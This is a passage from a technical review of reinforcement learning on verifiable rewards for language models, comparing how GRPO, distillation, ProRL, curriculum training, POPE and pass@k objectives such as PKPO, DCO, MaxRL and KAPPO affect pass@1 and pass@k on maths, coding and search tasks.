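Public models differ in their data, training length and starting point, so it is hard to tell what caused a model to lose answers. Yang therefore trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers and, in one case, a weaker KL penalty. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 of those problems that had reference solutions.

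The test used 3,000 new problems. Yang first drew 256 answers per problem from every model, then 4,096 fresh answers for the 700 hardest. The GRPO version with groups of eight raised pass@1 by 23 points, and the fine-tuned version raised it by 12. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234 and were still behind at k = 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The fine-tuned version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished with a lead of 24 problems.

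The band confirmed a crossover only for the GRPO version with groups of eight. At k = 4,096, the bands for all four GRPO versions included zero, so their deficits there could be due to chance. The band for fine-tuning stayed above zero.

GRPO also made the answers much more alike. The base model gave an average of 18 different final answers per problem, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned model and about 4 for the GRPO versions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because fine-tuning used reference solutions, which gave the model outside information that GRPO didn't provide. The runs were also short compared with those of DeepScaleR and ProRL, which used 17 to 30 times as many updates.

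### A checklist for the comparison

These results suggest how to check a trained model before relying on it for repeated sampling:

- Give both models the same prompts, leave out anything from the training set, and compare the results prompt by prompt.
- Set a generous token limit, report how often each model hits it, and check whether raising it changes the result.
- Draw enough samples per prompt to cover the largest k of interest, then spend the rest of the budget on more prompts, because prompts respond very differently to training. With about a million answers in total, Yang's simulated test detected a loss 88% of the time using 4,000 prompts and 128 samples per model, but only 49% of the time using 1,000 prompts and 512 samples.
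- Use a joint confidence band for the whole curve, and require both a clear early gain and a clear later loss before calling it a crossover.
- Sample at the k in question. From 256 samples per prompt, Yang's fitted models predicted roughly where the GRPO curves would cross, but for two of the five versions they got the sign of the difference at k = 4,096 wrong.
- Where the answers are easy to guess, read the solutions behind the rare successes.

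### How a gain on one problem can cost another

A small example shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a model has two strategies and uses each half the time. The first always solves 60% of the prompts and never solves the others, while the second always solves only the remaining 40%. The model can't predict from a prompt which strategy will solve it.

Every prompt starts with a success chance of 0.5. Training rewards the first strategy more often because it works on more prompts. If the model comes to use it 95% of the time, pass@1 becomes

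0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

With 32 tries, the model almost certainly solves every prompt in the larger group. For each prompt in the smaller group, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^32, or 0.81. Pass@32 is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.92, down from almost exactly 1.

| How often the model uses the first strategy | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass@32 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
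| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The last step of training has the worst trade-off between pass@1 and pass@32. Going from 95% to 99% raises pass@1 by less than one point and lowers pass@32 by 21 points. Stopping at 75% achieves half of the possible gain in pass@1 with almost no loss in pass@32.

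### Liu's "no free lunch" theorem

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this trade. It assumes that a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, with probabilities that don't depend on the prompt. Each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each prompt. Training multiplies a strategy's probability by exp(τ × its average success rate), where τ grows as training continues, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

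The theorem's main assumption is that, for each strategy, some prompts can be solved only with that strategy. Its conclusion is that any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. The strategies' probabilities sum to 1, so raising one lowers another, and the success rate falls on the prompts that only the strategy that became less likely can solve.

The result still holds if other strategies sometimes solve a specialist's prompts, as long as they do so rarely enough. Liu also shows that the trade is unavoidable exactly when the prompts can be given positive weights that make every strategy's total score the same. In the two-strategy example, counting each prompt in the smaller group one and a half times makes the totals equal.

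The theorem fails in several cases:

- One strategy may be at least as good as the others on every prompt. Using it more often then hurts nothing.
- A near-generalist can replace specialists even if each specialist is the best at something. Suppose strategy A solves three prompts with chances 1, 0.9 and 0.5, B with 0.9, 1 and 0.5, and C with 0.96, 0.96 and 1. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% has success rates of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.5. Switching entirely to C gives 0.96, 0.96 and 1, so no prompt loses.
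- If every prompt had its own separate set of probabilities, ideal training would never lower any prompt's success rate.

Doing worse on one prompt after training also doesn't guarantee a crossover. To guarantee one, Liu adds a second condition, that every strategy able to solve the hardest prompts has an average success rate below the base model's pass@1. Training then makes those prompts even harder to solve, so the base model must have the higher pass@k at some large enough k. If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest prompts, there may be no crossover.

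Liu proved all this for the idealised model and checked it on thousands of artificial cases, without training or running a language model. The only real data are published results for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO. On one competition benchmark, the trained model's lead over the original shrank from 14.9 points at k = 1 to 3.0 at k = 64, and at k = 256 the trained model was 0.8 points behind. On MATH-500, the curves didn't cross by k = 256. These results are consistent with the theorem but support it only weakly, because the 0.8-point deficit is small and has no confidence band.

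Yang's measurements fit the distinction between losing a prompt and crossing over. All four models tested at 32,000 tokens failed on some problems that their base models had solved, but only two had confirmed crossovers. A strategy that works on most problems and gives the same wrong answer on a few would produce something like the locked problems. Neither Yang nor Liu identified such strategies in a real model, so this explanation of the locked problems is still a guess.

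Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve. This follows only if training changes how often the model uses each strategy but not how well each strategy works. The AuxSpec model also got better at writing Lean that compiles, which would make many strategies more reliable at once. Liu's model of training cannot represent that kind of improvement.

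## Training that brings in answers the original model rarely or never gave

Liu's theorem treats training as a choice among strategies the model already has. Several methods are meant to go further and make a model solve problems that it used to fail even with hundreds of tries. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) says that people still debate whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means.

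### What counts as a new answer

A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so every finite text has some probability too, and no answer is strictly new to the model. But many correct answers are so improbable that nobody will ever sample them. If training raises the probability of one from a trillionth to a tenth, users can expect to see it about once in ten samples.

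*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "empirical support" as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once within a stated number of samples. An answer is new if its question enters this set after training.

Whether training seems to add new answers can depend on how many samples the original model gets. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong when the decoder always took the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when it was given 64 random samples per problem.

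A question outside the set may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, since a rate that low is compatible with 256 failures in a row.

A selection effect can also make training appear to add new answers. If p is 0.002 on some problem, the original model has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 tries. Someone who picks problems because the original model failed on them will therefore see some "new" successes even if training did nothing. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) selected hard maths problems on which a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times out of 128. When sampled again without further training, the same model had a pass@16 of 7.4%. A fair comparison uses fresh samples from both the original and trained models and counts problems lost as well as gained.

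### Distillation from a stronger teacher

The most direct way to add answers is distillation, in which a student model is fine-tuned on solutions written by a stronger teacher model, usually after developers discard the wrong ones. Because the teacher supplies the solutions, the student can learn from problems where all its own samples fail. Yue and colleagues found that a student of DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested.

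Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark to measure this kind of gain. They started with 53,682 competition problems and kept those with whole-number answers that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model couldn't solve in 16 tries. They also required one of two stronger OpenAI models to reproduce the reference answer, which removed problems that looked hard only because the answer key was wrong. They then drew 1,024 samples per problem from a range of small open models. Each trained model is tested on the problems its starting model failed to solve, and its score is the share it solves within 1,024 samples.

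| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 6 of 115 (5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 9 of 115 (8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 115 (10%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 21 of 99 (21%) |
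| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 66 of 112 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 77 of 116 (66%) |

The gap is large, but as Mayilvahanan and colleagues say, the comparison isn't like-for-like. The starting models for reinforcement learning had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they had gained much of the benefit of distillation. The 16-try filter also removed problems that a DeepSeek model solved easily, which made the test harder for the DeepSeek family than for Qwen3.

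Wu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset of maths problems. They fine-tuned one on supplied solutions and trained the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 samples per question, fine-tuning raised coverage on four of six benchmarks and left it unchanged on the other two, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher than the fine-tuned model with one sample (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.1% against 66.9%). The original model scored 63.2% with 256 samples.

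### ProRL and longer training on varied tasks

Distillation needs a teacher that can already solve the problems. In 2025, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues introduced prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), which tries to do without a teacher during the reinforcement learning stage. They argued that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many samples, but mainly in fields such as maths, which earlier training had covered well. They also argued that long training on a wider range of tasks can produce answers the base model doesn't give.

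Long runs tend to stall as the model's answers become more alike. ProRL adds several safeguards to GRPO:

- It lets probabilities rise further than they can fall before clipping stops them, so rare tokens in correct answers can gain more.
- It skips groups that are all correct or all wrong.
- It uses a KL penalty, but from time to time it replaces the reference model with the current one. With a fixed reference, the penalty would increasingly hold the model back.

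Wu and colleagues retested the result on 3,404 questions, drawing between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question, depending on the task. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, so they were unlikely to be biased against it. Version 2 of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck should produce roughly equal gains and losses, so it can't easily explain that imbalance. If anything, the questions probably favoured ProRL, because they included puzzles that ProRL's developers had highlighted as hard for the starting model.

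Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside maths, which fits the argument about less familiar tasks. On three kinds of puzzle (one-dimensional pattern completion, planning how to move boxes, and colouring 20-point graphs so that no two linked points match), version 1 kept its lead up to the largest number of samples tested. A big gain on one try isn't enough to show that training added new answers, because the gain can disappear with more tries. On another graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions on the first try and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved 100% within 2,048 tries. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one try against the starting model's 4%, but 30% with 1,024 tries against the starting model's 40%.

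More training steps don't add answers by themselves. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through 300 steps of DAPO. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 started at 70.0%, reached 73.3% at several points, and ended at 66.7%. On a set of olympiad problems, it fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

Some answers can't be reached by reasoning. If a model never learned who won a prize, training on other trivia won't teach it the winner. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made correct answers to factual questions much easier to sample, but the trained model's lead over the original narrowed as the number of samples approached 256. It concludes that training mostly made facts the model already had easier to recall, rather than adding new ones.

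ProRL's claim therefore seems right for a few kinds of puzzle but not for the trained model's abilities in general. Yang's confirmed crossover for ProRL on competition maths also supports this conclusion.

### Curriculum reinforcement learning

The problems a model can't yet solve usually produce all-fail groups, which teach GRPO nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, deal with this by combining a little distillation with reinforcement learning. They repeat three steps for three rounds:

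1. Sample the current model up to 256 times on each training problem and record when the first correct answer appears. Problems solved only after more than 32 samples are "Frontier" problems, and problems with no correct answer in 256 are "Beyond".
2. Choose 20 to 43 Frontier and Beyond problems that are close to being easier to solve. A teacher model writes a structured solution to each, including a check halfway through and a look at an alternative method, and the model is fine-tuned on these.
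3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes the hardest problems but still has enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Cai and colleagues tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The table shows average results across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 49.0% |
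| Plain RLVR | 12.8% | 48.5% |
| Curriculum training | 17.5% | 58.8% |

Before training, the five models had 538 failures between them, counting each problem once for every model that couldn't solve it in 256 tries. Curriculum training fixed 226 of these and introduced 38 new ones, a difference too large to be sampling luck.

The paper probably overstates the pass@1 gain. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, its summary lists a pass@1 of 63.9% after curriculum training, but its full pass@k curve shows a pass@1 of 46.1% and a pass@2 of 63.9%. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 tries, while Wu and colleagues measured 83.3% for a related model with 1.5 billion parameters. A short limit on answer length could explain this. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit, which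 Yang found in other RLVR models.

Plain RLVR was a weak baseline for some models. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while curriculum training raised it to 88.0%. But for Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR had a higher pass@256 than curriculum training on two of the three benchmarks.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of the choice of problems, since plain RLVR had neither. Over the three rounds, each model trained on only 60 to 103 teacher solutions, which probably don't contain much new mathematics. They may mainly have changed how the models laid out and checked their work, but testing that would require a run with the same solutions and no curriculum.

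### POPE and starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues' method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), uses human-written solutions without training the model to copy them. For each hard problem, they take one such solution and test several openings of different lengths. They keep the shortest one from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

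They then run GRPO on an equal mix of the original problems and the same problems with the opening attached. The model writes the rest, and the update applies only to what it writes.

This can help with the original problem because solving it requires reaching a useful halfway point and then finishing from there. Suppose the model reaches that point 1% of the time and finishes from it 2% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.02%, so only about one in 600 groups of eight answers contains a correct one. If practice with the opening provided raises the chance of finishing to 50%, the success rate rises to 0.5%. About one group in 25 then contains a correct answer, which is enough for ordinary training to make progress.

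Qu and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. They think the skills carry over because the model often revisits the supplied opening, and so practises steps close to those it could reach alone. When they told the model not to repeat or rephrase the opening, it solved more problems when given the opening but fewer when not given it, as their explanation predicts.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 hard problems. The table also shows results on HMMT 2025, a university-run competition for school students, which was not used in training.

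| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems: pass@1 | Hard problems: pass@16 | HMMT 2025: pass@1 | HMMT 2025: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on openings plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% |

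The models were trained on the hard problems, so those columns show how well each method learned them, not how well it generalised. HMMT is the better test of generalisation. On HMMT, POPE led plain reinforcement learning by 6.8 points at pass@1 but by only 3.7 points at pass@16, or about one problem in 30.

Fine-tuning on the full human solutions made the model worse at HMMT than before training. Human solutions are short and polished, while this model reasons at length and corrects itself. Qu and colleagues think that copying the human style disrupted its reasoning. Answers from outside therefore need to be ones the model can build on, as well as correct.

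POPE helped most when the training set also contained easy problems. With plain reinforcement learning, adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, because the updates mostly improved performance on problems the model could already solve. With POPE, training on the same mixture gave a pass@1 of 14.0% on the hard problems.

### PASS@(k,T) and agents that search

An agent with a search tool can get new information during an attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that measuring such agents requires two budgets. PASS@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with each attempt limited to T rounds of interaction with the environment. In their experiments, a round is one search.

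The T budget matters for questions like "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. More attempts with one search each are a poor substitute, though the agent sometimes remembers the missing fact or guesses it correctly.

Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, half of which needed chained searches. They fine-tuned one version on a demonstration for each question, built from annotations that identify the relevant paragraphs. They trained the other with GRPO, using a reward for the right answer. They tested both versions and the original model on 100 new chained-search questions, with 64 attempts at each. Every search returned one of ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

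| Searches allowed per attempt | Original model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 solved | 20 solved | 9 solved |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The reinforcement-trained agent solved 81 questions with five searches, while the original solved 77 and the supervised version solved 73. On a single attempt, the reinforcement-trained agent scored 33.5%, slightly below the original's 36.3%. This reverses the usual crossover, in which the trained model leads at k = 1 and falls behind at large k. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

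A net gain of four questions in 100 is too small to support that conclusion. The reinforcement-trained agent solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. A version of the agent saved 150 training steps earlier solved 78 questions, only one more than the original.

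The maths results in the same study give an idea of how much scores vary by chance. The supervised version solved 89 problems and the original solved 84, even though none of the training involved maths and the agents had no tool for it. Zhai and colleagues also simulated repeated sampling and got an average of 5.0 questions gained and 2.7 lost, with overlapping ranges of 2 to 8 and 1 to 5.

The difference between the two kinds of training has better support. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine chained-search questions that the supervised version missed, while the supervised version solved one that the reinforcement-trained agent missed. If each were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, although this was one of several comparisons. The supervised version also tried far fewer different sequences of searches, averaging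 15 per question, compared with 40 for the original and 46 for the reinforcement-trained agent. It was trained on demonstrations that followed a fixed template, so training on richer ones might have worked better.

Even if the gain of four is real, it may not involve new strategies. On the five questions gained, the original model often found the linking name but failed to use it properly in the next search, while the reinforcement-trained agent tended to copy the name directly into that search. Zhai and colleagues describe this as reweighting strategies the model already had.

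### Where the first correct answer comes from

Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success to learn from. The more convincing gains came from training that supplied these successes in another way. Distillation and POPE use solutions from outside the model. Curriculum training increases the difficulty gradually, so that learning to solve hard problems helps the model solve slightly harder ones. AuxSpec's partial credit worked similarly. Tools can help by returning new evidence, such as a paragraph that contains a missing name, but the search experiment is too small to show how much this adds.

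Qu and colleagues added easy problems to plain reinforcement learning, but this did not help with the hard ones. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem helped only if it was closely related to the hard one.

A model may need less of this outside help if its own samples are more varied. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately varied answers. This raised its pass@64 on new problems at the edge of its ability from 9.8% to about 20%, while training on ordinary independent samples raised it to 14.9% at best.

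## Training for the best of several attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers trains a model to succeed in one try, even if the user plans to draw a hundred samples. A user who can check all the samples needs only one of them to be right, so developers can instead train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. A model trained this way usually solves more problems with the same number of samples, but its pass@1 is often lower.

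### How the training update changes

Suppose one sample solves a prompt with probability p. The gradient of p is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise p fastest, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows the average of these gradients over prompts. On a single prompt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so by the chain rule

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p.

The direction for each prompt stays the same, but its weight changes. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 samples all fail, since another success adds nothing if one of them has already succeeded.

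At k = 8, the weight is 7.5 for p = 0.01 and 0.06 for p = 0.5. It equals 1 at about p = 0.26, so prompts the model solves less often than that count more than they do in pass@1 training, and the rest count less.

The extra weight still does nothing for a prompt when every sample in its group fails.

### Giving credit to the only correct answer

*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng et al., 2025) estimates this gradient by drawing k answers and crediting each one with how much the group's best score would drop without it. If answers are either right or wrong, an answer gets credit only when it is the only correct one in its group. With k = 8, this happens in 39% of groups when each answer's probability p of being correct is 1/8, but in only 7% when p = 0.01 and 3% when p = 0.5.

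The estimate is correct on average but noisy because so few groups contribute. Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average credit from each answer's credit, which makes the failed answers less likely. On average, this version trains for pass@(k−1) rather than pass@k, a small difference at k = 8.

They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on about 13,000 programming contest problems, using both a basic policy gradient method and PPO. These are the results on the test problems:

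| Method | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | pass@1 | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| Policy gradient | pass@8 | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| PPO | pass@1 | 24.9% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
| PPO, average credit subtracted | pass@8 | 22.6% | 45.1% | 56.3% |

With either method, the model trained for pass@8 solved more problems in ten tries than the model trained for pass@1 solved in a hundred, but it did worse on the first try. However, on a separate set of validation problems, the PPO version in the last row had a slightly higher pass@1 than ordinary PPO (21.6% against 20.0%).

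The choice of objective mattered less on competition maths. The 70-billion-parameter model already solved about 90% of the training problems within four tries, so few groups had exactly one correct answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training for pass@4 helped on the training problems, but ordinary training still did well at pass@4 on new problems.

### PKPO and using more samples than k

Tang and colleagues' method needs groups of exactly k answers. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) sample a larger number of answers, n, and average over every possible group of k. Their method, PKPO, is less noisy and lets developers choose k separately from n.

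For example, eight answers contain 70 different groups of four. PKPO credits each correct answer with the share of those groups in which it is the only correct one. If only one answer is correct, it gets 0.5. If two are correct, they get 0.29 each, and if five are correct, they get only 0.014 each. With six or more, every group of four contains at least two correct answers, so no answer gets credit.

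Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on basic Python problems with n = 16 and tested it on the 164 Codex problems. The last row is for Tang and colleagues' method, which requires k = n.

| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 37.7% | 48.2% | 55.1% | 61.0% |
| pass@4 | 36.5% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| pass@8 | 35.8% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| pass@16 (Tang and colleagues) | 34.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |

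Training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by two points and raised pass@16 by eleven. Training for pass@16 gave a lower pass@16 than training for pass@8 did. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to noise, since 16 answers contain only one group of 16.

### Including the selection step in training

Best-of-N also requires a scorer to pick out the good answer. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) includes this selection step in training. The model writes N answers, a scorer picks one, and the reward depends on whether that one is correct.

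The tests of this method on Gemma 2B used N = 32 and two kinds of scorer. When the scorer was an exact check, the method raised pass@32 on competition maths from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. In similar experiments on Python problems, the method raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

With a learned scorer, best-of-32 accuracy on the maths problems rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%, but pass@32 hardly changed. The model had probably learned to write correct answers that the scorer could recognise, without solving many more of the problems.

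### How ordinary fine-tuning makes a model too confident

Supervised fine-tuning can also lower pass@k. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition maths problems to give the answer without written reasoning.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
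| 2 epochs | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 epochs | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 epochs | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Over the four epochs, the model put more and more probability on its most probable answers, which were mostly wrong, so extra samples tended to repeat the same mistakes. Easy training problems made this worse. Late in the first epoch, an update on new problems from the easiest of five difficulty levels would have made the model worse at solving the test problems within 256 tries.

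The proposed remedy, direct coverage optimization (DCO), replaces the usual loss with

−log(1 − (1 − q)^N),

where q is the probability that the model gives the reference answer. This multiplies the ordinary fine-tuning update by

N(1 − q)^(N−1) q / (1 − (1 − q)^N).

At N = 256, the multiplier is 0.88 for q = 0.001, 0.21 for q = 0.01 and about 0.00003 for q = 0.05. Training therefore stops raising an answer's probability once it is well above 1/N. Chow and colleagues derived the same multiplier for reinforcement learning that uses only correct samples.

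The problem was milder in models that reason before they answer, as most now do. After five epochs on worked solutions, ordinary fine-tuning reached a pass@1 of 9.9% and a pass@64 of 60.9%. An approximate version of DCO reached a pass@1 of 7.8% and a pass@64 of 64.3%.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues also trained models to prove theorems in Lean, applying DCO to each step of the proof, where N controls how many different next steps the model keeps likely. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, DCO at four settings of N proved 55.8% to 56.5% of one test set, hardly more than the 55.6% from ordinary fine-tuning. But all five models together proved 62.2%, while the ordinary model proved 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. Models trained to search differently can miss different theorems, so a user with a proof checker may prove more by dividing the samples among several models.

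### Combining every value of k

Developers often don't know how many samples users will draw. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL), which Tajwar and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids choosing a single k by maximising the logarithm of p. The connection to pass@k comes from the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k samples all fail, so raising log p reduces the failure rates for every k at once, with each one divided by k. The pass@k weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), also has to be divided by k before summing, which gives

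1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

Without that division, the sum would be 1/p².

A training run can't include every k in the sum. Suppose it samples answers in groups of eight, averages the update over only the correct answers in each group, and skips groups with none. This gives the sum up to k = 8.

| Chance of success, p | Weight for pass@1 | Weight for pass@8 | Sum up to k = 8 | Full sum, 1/p |
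|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With groups of eight, MaxRL gives the hardest prompts about the same weight as pass@8 training does. But it never gives a prompt less weight than pass@1 training does, so the model keeps improving on prompts it already solves half the time.

### Why pass@1 can fall

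Pass@1 and pass@k never conflict on a single prompt, but they can conflict when a model is trained on many prompts, because an update that improves results on one prompt can worsen them on another. Barakat and colleagues call this effect prompt interference.

Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of solving each of nine easy prompts in one attempt, and a 0.05 probability of solving one hard prompt. An update raises the probability for the hard prompt by 0.02 and lowers it for each easy prompt by 0.01. Pass@1 falls from 0.815 to 0.808, so pass@1 training would move in the opposite direction. Pass@8 rises from 0.934 to 0.944, because the model is still almost certain to solve each easy prompt within eight attempts. In this example, even pass@2 training would favour the update.

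Interference between prompts doesn't always make pass@k training lower pass@1. If an update that helps the hard prompts also helps the easy ones, both scores can rise. Barakat and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether updates on the hard prompts in a particular dataset would lower average pass@1. The result can differ between datasets with the same pass@1.

They ran this check on two DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using maths problems that each model almost always or almost never solved. With equal weights, the average update from these problems would have raised pass@1, but with pass@k weights it would have lowered pass@1 for both models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones. This test probably exaggerates the conflict, because it left out problems of medium difficulty and measured gradients only in the model's final layer.

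A training experiment by Barakat and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs, each on 2,000 maths problems. On MATH-500, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. Pass@8 training therefore lowered pass@1, rather than just raising it less than pass@1 training would have. The pass@1 and pass@8 gradients pointed in slightly similar directions at the start, but they conflicted by step 125 and still did at the end.

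### KAPPO and penalties that depend on difficulty

Matrenok and colleagues showed that a model can be trained for pass@k without groups of k samples. Their method, KAPPO (@k Adaptive Pressure for Policy Optimization), uses ordinary pass@1 training but varies the KL penalty from prompt to prompt.

With a KL penalty of strength β, ideal pass@1 training multiplies each prompt's odds of success by e^(1/β). Matrenok and colleagues proved that ideal pass@k training does the same with β replaced by

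β / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1)),

where p* is the prompt's success rate after training. The penalty is therefore weak on hard prompts and strong on easy ones. To find p*, they solve

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β × (log-odds of p* − log-odds of p).

Solving this for β = 0.5 gives:

| p before training | After ideal pass@1 training | After ideal pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
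| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.90 |

If the four prompts are equally common, pass@1 training gives a pass@1 of 0.60 and a pass@4 of 0.79. Pass@4 training gives 0.54 and 0.88. Its pass@1 is lower because it stops improving a prompt sooner, once four tries are likely to solve it. The trade-off doesn't come from interference, since no prompt gets worse than it was before training.

Matrenok and colleagues estimate p for each training prompt from 30 samples of the original model, then solve for p*. They can then run an existing training method with one new sample per prompt at each step. Multiplying a prompt's reward by k(1 − p*)^(k−1) has the same effect as weakening its penalty. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO needs a small change because dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the multiplier.

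They compared KAPPO with PKPO on the hardest level of a competition maths dataset, using two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | None | 37.4% | 63.2% | 81.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | KAPPO, k = 2 | 65.3% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | KAPPO, k = 4 | 64.5% | 84.4% | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | PKPO, k = 4 | 64.3% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
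| Qwen3-4B | None | 23.9% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
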